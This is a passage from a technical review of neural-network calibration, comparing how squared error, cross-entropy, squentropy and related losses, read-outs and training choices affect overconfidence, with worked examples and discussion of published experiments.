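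An example shows why the result is overconfidence. Suppose the true weights w* have norm 1 and there are 20 examples per weight. To a first approximation, Bai and colleagues' equations give fitted weights ŵ equal to w* plus a perpendicular error with a squared norm of about 0.24. By Pythagoras, ŵ has norm √1.24, or about 1.11, so it is too long and points about 26 degrees away from w*. The multiplier m is 1/1.24, or about 0.81.

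Now suppose the model forecasts 0.8, for which its logit is 1.386. The true logit averages only 1.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.754. The true logit also varies around that average, and the logistic curve flattens as it rises, so the cases with lower logits pull the average probability down by more than the higher ones push it up. The average comes to 0.745. The model forecasts 0.8 and is right 74.5% of the time, with most of the gap coming from the excess length of the weights. (The full equations also lengthen ŵ slightly along the correct direction, which widens the gap a little.)

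Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size, and the curves matched the theory closely. They also fitted a five-class version to 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. It was overconfident on the true labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from the fitted model. The model has the right form for the artificial labels, so a wrong form cannot be the cause of its overconfidence on them.

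The direction of the error depends on how n compares with d. Classical statistics keeps the number of weights fixed while the data grow without limit. The random error in calibration is then of order 1/√n and is about equally likely to be positive or negative, which hides the much smaller bias. Bai and colleagues argue that their limit, in which the number of weights grows with the data, is closer to practice. Their theorem covers only training without a penalty on the weights. A penalty that shortens ŵ without turning it much further from w* reduces the overconfidence, though the best penalty for calibration may not be the best for accuracy.

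#### How the shape of the read-out matters

Bai and colleagues next replaced the logistic function with other S-shaped curves, pairing each with the loss whose gradient with respect to the model's output is again the predicted probability minus the outcome. They proved that, with ample data, the model is overconfident at any forecast above 0.5 where the curve is flattening or straight. Where the curve steepens sharply enough, variation in the true output raises the average probability instead of lowering it, and the model can be underconfident.

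They constructed such a curve, 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for outputs z between −2π and 2π, with small adjustments to make it smooth. It is almost flat at z = 0 and then steepens. In simulations the model was underconfident only for forecasts between 0.50 and 0.51, because elsewhere the weights' excess length had a larger effect than the curve's shape. No S-shaped curve can give underconfidence at every forecast, since each must flatten as it approaches 1.

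Squared error also gives outputs that are too extreme on new data when examples outnumber weights and nothing penalizes the norm of the weights. Its read-out is linear, so variation around the average does no harm, but least-squares weights fitted to noisy labels equal the true weights plus a random error, which makes their norm too large on average. Changing the loss changes the size of this effect more readily than its direction.

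### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, reached a more favorable conclusion about both losses. They asked what condition a trained model must satisfy to be calibrated, even if its forecasts are far from η. Their answer concerns post-processing rules, such as temperature scaling, which replace each forecast with another number without using the input again.

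For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing rule lowers its expected loss. If a model predicts 0.9 on cases that are positive 80% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers the expected loss. If 90% of those cases are positive, replacing 0.9 with any other value raises it.

#### The post-processing gap

No network is perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues needed a version that tolerates small errors. They define the post-processing gap for squared error as the largest reduction in expected loss that a gentle correction to the forecast can achieve. A correction is gentle if the amount it adds changes no faster than the forecast. If the forecast moves from 0.60 to 0.61, the amount added may change by at most 0.01.

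They also replace ECE with the smooth calibration error. For this measure, each forecast gets a weight between −1 and 1, and the weight may change no faster than the forecast. The smooth calibration error is the largest possible average of weight × (outcome − forecast), over all choices of weights. Their main theorem for squared error says that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

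For a fair coin with a forecast of 0.6, the smooth calibration error is 0.1. Correcting the forecast to 0.5 lowers the expected squared error from 0.26 to 0.25, a reduction of 0.01, which is the square of the smooth calibration error. In general, if no gentle correction can lower the expected squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

Smooth calibration error can differ greatly from ECE. Suppose a model forecasts 0.49 for cases that are always negative and 0.51 for an equal number that are always positive. The exact ECE is 0.49, because each forecast is 0.49 away from the actual frequency in its group. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0049, because moving every forecast by 0.01, to 0.5, would make the model perfectly calibrated. Theorists like the smooth measure because a tiny change in the forecasts cannot change it much, but a guarantee about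 it does not automatically apply to the ECE figures that experimenters report.

For cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues apply the correction to the logit, where an extra network layer would normally act, and limit its size to 4. They obtain a similar pair of inequalities:

2 × (logit version of smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 4 × (logit version of smooth calibration error).

The logit version is never smaller than the ordinary smooth calibration error, so a small gap under cross-entropy also guarantees calibration. Correcting probabilities directly would work less well. If a model forecasts almost 0 and almost 1 where the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, its smooth calibration error is modest, but the possible reduction in log loss grows without limit as the forecasts approach 0 and 1. The theorems cover only two classes, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends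 the link between calibration and post-processing to any number of classes.

#### When logistic regression fails

The condition does not always hold, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues quote a claim from the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it directly minimizes log loss. They refute it with a counterexample that has one input, x, and two equally common classes. The values of x are spread evenly between −3 and 1 for negative cases and between −1 and 3 for positive cases. The true probability of a positive label is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

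Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest expected log loss has a logit of about 1.45x. Its forecast rises from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout that range. The event happens half the time when the model forecasts 0.75 and every time when it forecasts 0.85. The model is therefore overconfident at 0.75 and underconfident at 0.85, and sampling error causes neither problem.

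A model that always forecasts 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated here, but its log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the fitted curve. The fitted curve has the lower loss despite its miscalibration because its forecasts carry far more information. A rule that replaced every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, and pushed the others to 0 or 1, would cut the loss further, to 0.347, and a gentler correction would achieve part of that reduction. Logistic regression cannot apply such a rule because its logit must be a straight line in x. Temperature scaling would not help, since dividing the logit by a constant gives another straight line, and training has already found the best one.

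Bai and colleagues' result is consistent with this theory. With 20 examples per weight, their fitted model has the lowest possible loss on its training data, but multiplying its logits by about 0.8 would lower its loss on new data. This post-processing gap means the model is miscalibrated. It was trained on too little data, whereas the model with overlapping classes has too rigid a form.

#### Why deep networks might be different

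Unlike logistic regression, a deep network can represent a gentle correction with a few extra layers. If such a correction would noticeably lower the loss, Błasiok and colleagues expect that training would usually find it, or that an engineer would add the layers and retrain. State-of-the-art networks should then gain little from simple post-processing, and so should be calibrated. They call the connection to real networks heuristic and say they have no proof that ordinary training produces a calibrated network.

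They do prove a precise version for an idealized training method. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest expected squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity, and a gentle correction never raises complexity by more than 1. If some correction lowered the squared error by more than λ, the corrected model would have a lower total, so training would have found that model instead. The post-processing gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ, or 0.01 when λ = 0.0001.

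The argument about engineers assumes that they care about loss on new data. But many select models by accuracy, which usually stays the same when confidence is corrected, so they could miss a large post-processing gap.

### From expected loss to training loss

Błasiok and colleagues analyze expected loss over all possible data, but models are trained on only a sample. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) proved that the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a generalization gap. The gap shrinks with more examples and grows with the variety of functions the model can represent. A network that has memorized its labels has almost no calibration error on its training set, so the generalization gap accounts for nearly all its calibration error on new data.

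A penalty on the weights controls both parts. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, proved this for kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to each training example. (Very wide networks in lazy training behave much like them.) A strong penalty raises the calibration error on the training data, and a weak one lets the model follow noise. If the penalty is chosen to minimize their bound for squared error, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/6) in any number of input dimensions. Halving it always takes 64 times more data, whereas Hu and colleagues' bound needs 275 billion times more in ten dimensions. (Fujisawa and Futami state a rate of n^(−1/4), but that holds the penalty fixed, and the part of the bound due to the penalty then never shrinks.)

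The improvement comes from requiring only calibration instead of the correct probability at every input. Fujisawa and Futami prove a similar result for cross-entropy, so the advantage that Hu and colleagues claim for squared error does not extend to calibration alone. The bounds are still too loose for practical use. For a Gaussian kernel, a common choice, the squared-error bound with a million examples and the best penalty is about 0.38 at 95% probability, far above the errors that matter.

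Fujisawa and Futami trained a model on artificial data with cross-entropy and an extremely strong penalty. The penalty made the model predict the overall share of positives for every example, which brought its calibration error close to zero.

### Do massive datasets solve the problem?

Błasiok and colleagues use the difference between training loss and expected loss to explain why some generations of networks were calibrated and others were not. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new data, which a simple correction could still reduce. With a massive dataset, lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the expected loss. If no simple correction can reduce the training loss any further, then one should reduce the expected loss by almost nothing. This argument applies to either proper loss, so on this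 account the choice between them matters less than the amount of data.

Their main historical evidence is *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families in 2021. The well-calibrated families included Vision Transformers, which had been trained on very large datasets. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy. It had been trained on images paired with text and classified the test photographs without further training on that task.

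One result in the same study fits the explanation badly. The researchers compared versions of one convolutional network, BiT, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More data consistently improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one size of network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers concluded that the network's design matters more than the amount of data.

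This comparison is an imperfect test of the massive-data argument. However many images the BiT models had seen before, they all finished training on the same 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so their final training loss came from the same modest dataset. Temperature scaling also removes a uniform excess of confidence, the error that more data would be most likely to prevent. Still, the result counts against any simple claim that a larger first dataset is enough.

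In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs on ImageNet and found all of them underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. Błasiok and colleagues had expected that such a simple correction would not much improve a highly accurate, extensively pretrained network.

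One possible reason is that modern training often changes the loss, for example with label smoothing. If the target for the correct class is 0.9, a network that fits it perfectly will be 90% confident on cases it always gets right. Minimizing cross-entropy then fits the network to the smoothed labels instead of the true frequencies, so the theorem no longer guarantees calibration. The 2021 study found strong underconfidence only in one family, the only one trained with label smoothing.

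The theorem also applies to only one data distribution at a time. Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling to correct the EVA model on ordinary photographs, then tested it on heavily corrupted ones. The correction raised its ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption, because it removed an underconfidence that had partly offset the model's loss of accuracy on the corrupted photographs.

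Language models come closer to meeting the theory's conditions. Many pass over their training text only once, so the loss on each new batch is computed on text the model has not yet fitted. Błasiok and colleagues cite this as a setting where training loss can be a reasonable proxy for expected loss.

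## Experiments that change only the loss of a classifier

In theory, squared error and cross-entropy both give calibrated probabilities if data are plentiful and the model is flexible enough. To see what happens in practice, researchers train the same network twice on the same data and change only the loss. The first large comparison measured only accuracy. Later ones also measured calibration, and their results seem to conflict. Squared error was better calibrated than cross-entropy in a 2021 study but often far worse in a 2023 study. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies converted the network's outputs into probabilities.

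### Accuracy

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, found little evidence to justify the then nearly universal practice of training neural classifiers with cross-entropy. They compared cross-entropy with squared error on 28 tasks involving text, speech and images, averaging five runs per task. They kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, but for squared error they adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step), removed the softmax and, for most tasks with many classes, rescaled the targets. Squared error was at least as accurate as cross-entropy on 22 of the 28 tasks.

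Many of these results are ties or very small wins. BERT, an early language model, labeled film reviews as positive or negative with 94.0% accuracy after training with squared error and 93.9% with cross-entropy. Squared error had its largest advantage on a paraphrase test, where a small network scored 73.2% with it and 69.4% with cross-entropy. It had its largest disadvantage on ImageNet, where one network scored 74.6% with it and 77.0% with cross-entropy. Squared error sometimes needed longer training. When Hui and Belkin limited it to the same number of passes through the data as cross-entropy, it was equal or better on 11 of the 14 text tasks, down from 12 without that limit.

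Hui and Belkin did not measure calibration. They argued that accuracy matters more than calibration in many practical settings and that cross-entropy's probabilities are too unreliable to count as a clear advantage.

### Why squared error needs rescaling

Squared error trains poorly when there are many classes. With 100 classes and the usual targets of 1 and 0, a network that outputs 0 everywhere already matches 99 of its 100 targets. In *Exploring the Role of Loss Functions in Multiclass Classification*, Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak (2020) trained a large image network with squared error and with cross-entropy. On 25 classes from CIFAR-100, both losses reached perfect training accuracy. On all 100 classes, cross-entropy did so again, but squared error stalled below 20% test accuracy, even after a search for better learning rates. The network had 36.5 million weights for 5 million targets, so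 it was large enough to fit them.

Demirkaya and colleagues then multiplied the error on the correct class by about 10, the square root of the number of wrong classes. Test accuracy rose to about 65%. Too large a multiplier also fails, because the network can then achieve a low loss by outputting 1 for every class.

Hui and Belkin changed the target as well. With K classes, their rescaled loss is

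(1/K) × [a × (correct output − M)² + sum of the squares of the other outputs],

where a is the extra weight on the correct class and M is its new target. Ordinary squared error has a = 1 and M = 1. They used a = 1 and M = 15 for two speech tasks with 42 and 52 classes, and a = 15 and M = 30 for tasks with 1,000 classes. The rule was not strict, since they left a text task with 204 classes unscaled.

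An engineer could avoid these targets by keeping the softmax and applying squared error to the probabilities, but Hui and Belkin found that the softmax seemed to impede training. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) suggests why. In its simplified model, squared error after softmax learns at the speed of cross-entropy multiplied by

K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the correct class. At the start of training p is 1/K, so the factor is also 1/K. With 1,000 classes, learning begins a thousand times more slowly.

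### Conflicting results on calibration

Hu and colleagues, who had proved theorems in favor of squared error, also tested it on photographs. They trained ResNets, a standard type of image network, five times with each loss on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used default settings except for the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step), for which they chose the better of two combinations.

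| Dataset and loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.15% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 95.04% | 0.0097 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 79.82% | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, squared error | 78.91% | 0.068 |

Training with squared error cut the calibration error by about two-thirds on CIFAR-10 and by about a quarter on CIFAR-100, but lowered accuracy slightly. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.005, so random differences in the starting weights are unlikely to explain the results.

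By contrast, *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) found much worse calibration with squared error than with cross-entropy. On the MNIST handwritten digits, both losses gave an accuracy of 97.7%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.6% for cross-entropy and 75.0% for squared error. The squared-error network was almost always right, but its average confidence was less than 25%. On a task that sorts programming questions into 20 topics, the ECE was 16.2% for cross-entropy and 69.2% for squared error.

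### How the read-out explains the conflict

Hu and colleagues did not use targets of 0 and 1. They gave each class a code, which is a point on a sphere, and placed the points as far apart as possible. With two classes the codes are −1 and +1, and with three they form the corners of an equilateral triangle. The network learns to output the code of the correct class. If the label is uncertain, the best output under squared error is the average of the codes, weighted by the true probabilities. Inverting that average gives the read-out:

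probability of class k = [(K − 1) × (output · code of k) + 1] / K.

The dot stands for the inner product, which is 1 when the output equals the code of class k and −1/(K − 1) when it equals the code of another class. With ten classes, a network that outputs the code of "cat" therefore gives cat a probability of 1 and every other class 0. If the output points the same way but is half as long, cat gets 0.55 and each of the others 0.05.

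Hui and colleagues instead fitted the outputs to 0 and 1 and then applied softmax. As they point out, this caps the confidence of a network that hits its targets at

e / (e + K − 1).

The cap is 73.1% for two classes, 23.2% for ten and 2.7% for a hundred. If a network always reports a confidence equal to the cap and is right more often than that, its ECE is simply its accuracy minus the cap. This rough prediction works for some of the tasks in their results but not for others (all figures in percent):

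| Task | Classes | Cap | Accuracy | Accuracy minus cap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 73.1 | 94.0 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 2 | 73.1 | 90.6 | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| text5 (paper titles) | 5 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 44.1 | 46.7 |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| text20 (programming questions) | 20 | 12.5 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 23.2 | 67.0 | 43.8 | 65.4 |
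| STL-10 (photographs) | 10 | 23.2 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 40.3 |

On SST-2, text5, MNIST and text20, the prediction is within three percentage points of the reported ECE, so the read-out accounts for nearly all of the apparent miscalibration. If the MNIST network's outputs match their targets on new digits and we read them directly as probabilities, its confidence is about 100% and its ECE is about 2.3%, close to the 1.6% for cross-entropy.

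It seems likely that the rows for SVHN and STL-10 were mixed up, though nothing in the study confirms it. The predictions for the two datasets are off by more than 20 points in opposite directions, and both would be within four points if the two accuracies were swapped. The cross-entropy results also suggest a mix-up. On STL-10, cross-entropy has a reported accuracy of 93.7% and an ECE of 26.1%, but a network that is right 93.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 6.3 points. With SVHN's accuracy of 68.9%, ordinary overconfidence could produce an ECE of 26.1%.

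QNLI is a real exception. An ECE of 4.2% means that the average confidence was at least 86.4%, well above the cap, so the outputs must have gone far past their targets of 0 and 1. On a subset of enwik8, a text dataset, squared error has an accuracy of 47.3% and an ECE of 70.6%, but a network that was always 100% confident would have an ECE of only 52.7%. To reach 70.6%, the network would have to be more confident when wrong than when right, so the entry is more likely to be an error.

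#### Rescaled targets under softmax

Raising the target M raises the cap. With 100 classes, the cap is 2.7% at M = 1 and 99.6% at M = 10. If a = 1, changing M only rescales the best outputs, so it affects softmax confidence in the same way as temperature scaling.

Hui and colleagues report eleven comparisons with rescaled targets. Squared error was better calibrated than cross-entropy in three of them and worse in eight, usually by less than four percentage points. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 12.7%, compared with 17.9% for cross-entropy. Rescaling removes the huge errors, but Hui and Belkin introduced it to help training, not to improve calibration, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the loss itself.

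No single value of M makes softmax return the true probability for every input. Suppose there are two classes and the network's outputs are exactly M times the true probabilities. Softmax then returns a true probability of 0.6 correctly only if M is 2.03, 0.9 only if M is 2.75, and 0.99 only if M is 4.69. With M = 10, a true probability of 0.6 becomes a confidence of 0.88, and with M = 1 it becomes 0.55. Softmax can therefore make the same network look overconfident or underconfident, depending on M, which the engineer chose for other reasons.

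Hu and colleagues used a read-out that matches their loss, so their comparison is fairer. However, they tested only two network-dataset pairs and did not apply temperature scaling to the cross-entropy networks. Temperature scaling might have removed much of the difference.

### Is squared error proper?

The same confusion has led to a disagreement over whether to call mean squared error a proper scoring rule. Morosini and colleagues, who wrote that it is not one, used it to train a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ECE on the training images rose and stayed high, whereas under cross-entropy it rose and later fell. They attribute this to the softmax cap.

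Other authors treat squared error as proper. Fujisawa and Futami define it on a forecast between 0 and 1 and list it with cross-entropy as one of two proper losses. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) holds that squared error exactly satisfies the condition its method needs, and recommends temperature scaling for networks trained with cross-entropy. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* instead holds that squared error on logits defines no probabilities, so cross-entropy cannot be used to evaluate such a network.

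These positions are compatible once we specify the read-out, which is how we convert outputs to probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 then minimize the expected squared error. If we read them directly as probabilities, the loss is proper. If we pass them through softmax, they become 0.65 and 0.35, so the combination of loss and read-out is improper. Without a read-out, we can't say whether the loss is proper. Hui and Belkin describe squared error as "also known as the Brier score", but they remove the softmax, so the name fits only if we read the outputs directly as probabilities.

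*A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) points out that an improper rule can still reveal the true probability if its distortion is known and reversible. The distortion from this combination is both. The natural logarithm of 0.646/0.354 is 0.6, which is the difference between the original outputs. Since those outputs add up to 1, they must have been 0.8 and 0.2.

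The weight a in the rescaled loss causes a distortion of its own. If a class has true probability η, its best output is

M × aη / (1 + (a − 1)η).

With a = 15, a class with a 50% chance gets an output of 0.94M. Dividing the output by M and treating the result as a probability would be badly overconfident. Solving the formula for η recovers the correct 50%.

### Squentropy

Hui and colleagues compared the two losses mainly in order to test a third, which they call squentropy. It adds to cross-entropy the average squared logit of the wrong classes:

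squentropy = −ln(probability of the correct class) + [sum of squared wrong logits] / (K − 1).

Under cross-entropy alone, a network can become more confident by raising the correct logit or by lowering the wrong ones. Squentropy holds the wrong logits near zero, so only the correct one can keep growing. Confidence can still approach 1, but Hui and colleagues expect it to do so more slowly. In three image networks, squentropy kept the norm of the last layer's weights much smaller than cross-entropy did throughout training.

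Squentropy had the best or joint best accuracy on 24 of 34 tasks and the lowest ECE on 26 of 32. The softmax cap put squared error at a disadvantage on many of these tasks, so cross-entropy is the more informative comparison. Squentropy had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on 27 of the 32 tasks. On CIFAR-100, squentropy's ECE was 10.9% and cross-entropy's was 17.9%. In one speech network, however, squentropy had an ECE of 7.1% and cross-entropy 2.7%. Hui and colleagues also tested 121 small tabular datasets, and squentropy was better calibrated than cross-entropy on 83 of them.

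"Cut your Losses with Squentropy" tests squentropy on most tasks with hyperparameters tuned for cross-entropy, which makes squentropy's results more impressive. Switching to squentropy requires changing one line of code and adds no hyperparameters.

Squentropy is not proper under softmax. If there are two classes and the true probability of one is 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.63. With ten classes, and the remaining 0.2 spread evenly over the other nine, it is lowest at 0.67. When the label is one of the other classes, the squared term penalizes the logit of the more likely class, which lowers confidence. This helps a network that would otherwise be overconfident. But with noisy labels and enough data, a network trained with cross-entropy would approach 0.8, while one trained with squentropy would remain underconfident. Label smoothing and focal loss involve a similar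 trade-off.

### Comparisons that use softmax for both losses

The dispute over read-outs disappears if both networks end in softmax and one trains on the Brier score of its probabilities. Both losses are then strictly proper. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) included this comparison in a test on 1,797 small images of digits.

| Loss | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
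|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.136 | 0.124 |
| Brier score | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.148 | 0.125 |

The Brier score gave somewhat worse calibration, but temperature scaling removed nearly all of the difference, so the two networks differed mainly in the scale of their logits. Cross-entropy and three other losses gave accuracies of 96% to 97% on these digits. If the Brier network was about as accurate, it must have been partly underconfident, because overconfidence alone could not have raised its ECE above 0.04. This fits the Brier score's small gradient at high probabilities, which slows the growth of confidence before training stops.

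Sarkar warns against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers. Each loss had only five runs, and with five pairs the statistical test he used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one loss does better in every pair. He also used the same learning rate for all losses in the main comparison, which may suit some better than others.

In another test, Sarkar replaced 40% of the training labels with wrong ones and kept the test labels correct. Cross-entropy reached an accuracy of 91.5% but an ECE of 0.391. A weighted version of the Brier score did little better, with an ECE of 0.350. Both losses are strictly proper, so they reward matching the probabilities in the training data, including its errors. The training labels were right only 60% of the time, so the calibrated confidence for the training data was 0.6, which is far too low for clean labels. Mean absolute error, which is not proper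 and favors certainty in the most likely class, had an ECE of 0.028.

*Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) proposes a loss that compares the probability the model gives each example's class on that example with the probabilities it gives that class on the other examples in the batch. The paper proves that this loss is strictly proper under a mild condition. On small image datasets, with training sets of 2,000 or 5,000 photographs, it reports better accuracy and calibration with this loss than with cross-entropy, the Brier score and several other losses.

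Researchers can also change the loss used to adjust a network's probabilities after training. *h-calibration* (2025) compared log loss and the Brier score for such an adjustment on 17 measures of calibration, keeping everything else the same. Neither loss was consistently better, which suggests that neither has a general advantage for adjusting a trained network. The experiment didn't test how the two losses affect training itself.

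### Tuning, small samples and grouping

The rest of the training setup can affect calibration more than the loss does. Hu et al. and Hui et al. both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. Hu's networks had an accuracy of 95.15% and an ECE of 2.8%, while Hui's had an accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 10.0%. This gap of 7.2 percentage points in ECE is four times the gap that Hu et al. found between the two losses.

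Keeping all other settings the same can still favor one loss. Hui and Belkin's settings came from work on cross-entropy, and they believe squared error would do better with settings of its own. Weight decay especially complicates comparisons of calibration, because the same penalty can hold confidence down under cross-entropy while barely affecting it under squared error, as in the one-weight example. A fair test would tune the settings for each loss separately for calibration on held-out data, and also compare the networks after temperature scaling.

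Small test sets make calibration measurements noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, the number it gets right will typically differ from 80 by three or four, which gives a calibration gap of about 0.03 by chance. Sarkar's test set had about 360 images, which he divided into 15 groups, and the difference between cross-entropy and the Brier score was 0.017. Of the 121 tabular datasets, 90 had at most 5,000 examples. Small differences on individual datasets therefore mean little, though wins across many datasets are better evidence than a win on any single one.

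Grouping predictions by confidence to compute ECE can also hide whether a network is more confident when it is right. When Hui and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with unscaled squared error, its confidence was below 0.1 on every test image. With ten groups of equal width, all the predictions fall into the first one, so ECE is just accuracy minus average confidence.

Sarkar gives an example of a misleadingly low ECE. He trained networks on ten classes, the largest with 30 times as many examples as the smallest, and tested them on balanced data. Networks trained with cross-entropy classified only 16% of the test examples correctly, but their ECE was 0.042 because their confidence was also close to chance level. Training with a version of cross-entropy that corrects for class sizes gave 63% accuracy and a slightly higher ECE of 0.051.

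## Experiments that track or limit confidence during training

Several studies have measured calibration repeatedly during training, because comparing finished networks does not show when overconfidence sets in. Others have tried to limit confidence by changing the loss or the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

### Log loss can worsen while accuracy improves

Guo and colleagues tracked the test error and test log loss of a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100. Both dropped immediately when they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250. The log loss then began to rise again, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have given better probabilities but two more errors per hundred images. Guo and colleagues concluded that large networks do overfit, but that overfitting harms their probabilities and not their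 predicted classes.

Temperature scaling removed most of this calibration error. Guo and colleagues divided the logits by a single number, chosen to minimize log loss on 5,000 held-out images. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling, which mixes the logits of different classes, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it had to fit about 10,000 parameters on 5,000 images. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier, learned almost the same multiplier for every class. Most of the miscalibration in these networks therefore came from logits that were all too large by the same factor, which is what growing weights would produce.

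Guo and colleagues also found that calibration got worse as they added layers, widened them or reduced weight decay. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best, so an engineer who tunes weight decay for accuracy will probably choose too little for calibration. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors alone causes miscalibration.

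### Calibrated on training data, overconfident on test data

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) split the test ECE into the training ECE and a generalization gap. They trained a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks for 100 epochs on 10,000 synthetic images.

Before about batch 1,000, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though the test error was above 20% for part of that time. Around batch 992, most of the network's predictions began to have a confidence of 0.9 or higher. The test error continued to fall, but the test ECE rose. By batch 4,032, the training error and training ECE were near zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error. When Carrell and colleagues instead trained the network on fresh images throughout, its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

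Across several network designs, Carrell and colleagues found that the gap between training and test ECE was no larger than the gap between training and test error. They present this as an observation about networks trained with cross-entropy and say it is not universal. Part of the pattern is arithmetic. If a network classifies every training image correctly with full confidence, its training error and training ECE are both zero, and overconfidence alone can't raise its test ECE above its test error. An underconfident network can break the pattern. For example, a network that is always right but only 90% confident has zero error and an ECE of 0.10.

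They also report that networks are usually well calibrated on their training data throughout training. Morosini and colleagues found an exception in a small network with two hidden layers, whose training ECE rose to a peak before falling toward zero. Sharpness, which measures how fast the gradient changes when the weights move in the most sensitive direction, rose and fell at about the same time. With plain gradient descent, the correlation between ECE and sharpness was 0.83 on training images and 0.96 on test images. With Muon, an optimizer that makes steps of similar size in all directions, the correlation was 0.63 on training images and −0.10 on test images, so sharpness is not a dependable sign of calibration on new data.

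### How margins control the training ECE

Morosini and colleagues explain the fall in training ECE with a theorem about margins. Suppose a network with K classes classifies every training example correctly. Accuracy is then 1 in every group of predictions, so the ECE is just the average of 1 minus the probability of the correct class. Let Q be the average of e^(−margin) over the training examples. Then

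Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q.

The bounds follow from softmax, which gives the nearest rival e^(−margin) times the probability of the correct class and gives no other rival a higher probability. With ten classes and a margin of 5 on every example, Q is 0.0067 and the training ECE is between 0.0007 and 0.061. With a margin of 10, the ECE is at most 0.0004. As the margins grow, the training ECE goes to zero, even if the network has memorized noisy labels.

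The smallest margins have the most influence on Q. If 99 examples have a margin of 10 and one has a margin of 1, that one example accounts for about 99% of Q.

The upper bound also holds for test data but gives little information there. A misclassified example has a negative margin, so its term in the average Q is greater than 1. Q is therefore at least as large as the error rate. With ten classes, the upper bound exceeds 1, the highest possible ECE, whenever the error rate is above 11%. Every network in the ResNet-20 experiments by Morosini and colleagues had a higher error rate than that on test images.

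Growing logits also raise a network's confidence in its mistakes. If a two-class network misclassifies a test image with a margin of −2, it is 88% confident in the wrong class. Doubling all its logits raises that to 98%.

Morosini and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and four optimizers. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small batches, the ECE was 0.000 on training images and 0.081 on test images. They reported test results from the step with the best validation loss, well before the end of training. It is unclear whether the training results come from the same step, and if they come from a later one, the two ECEs were measured on networks with different weights.

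With Muon, the ECE was 0.003 on training images and 0.065 on test images. In ResNet-20, the test ECE was slightly lower with Muon than with SGD. Morosini and colleagues, however, describe severe overconfidence on test images as a particular problem of Muon, caused by unusually large training margins. That may be true of their smaller network.

### Giving the logits a finite target

Label smoothing changes the targets so that certainty is no longer the best output. With two classes and targets of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, the loss on one example is

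−0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p),

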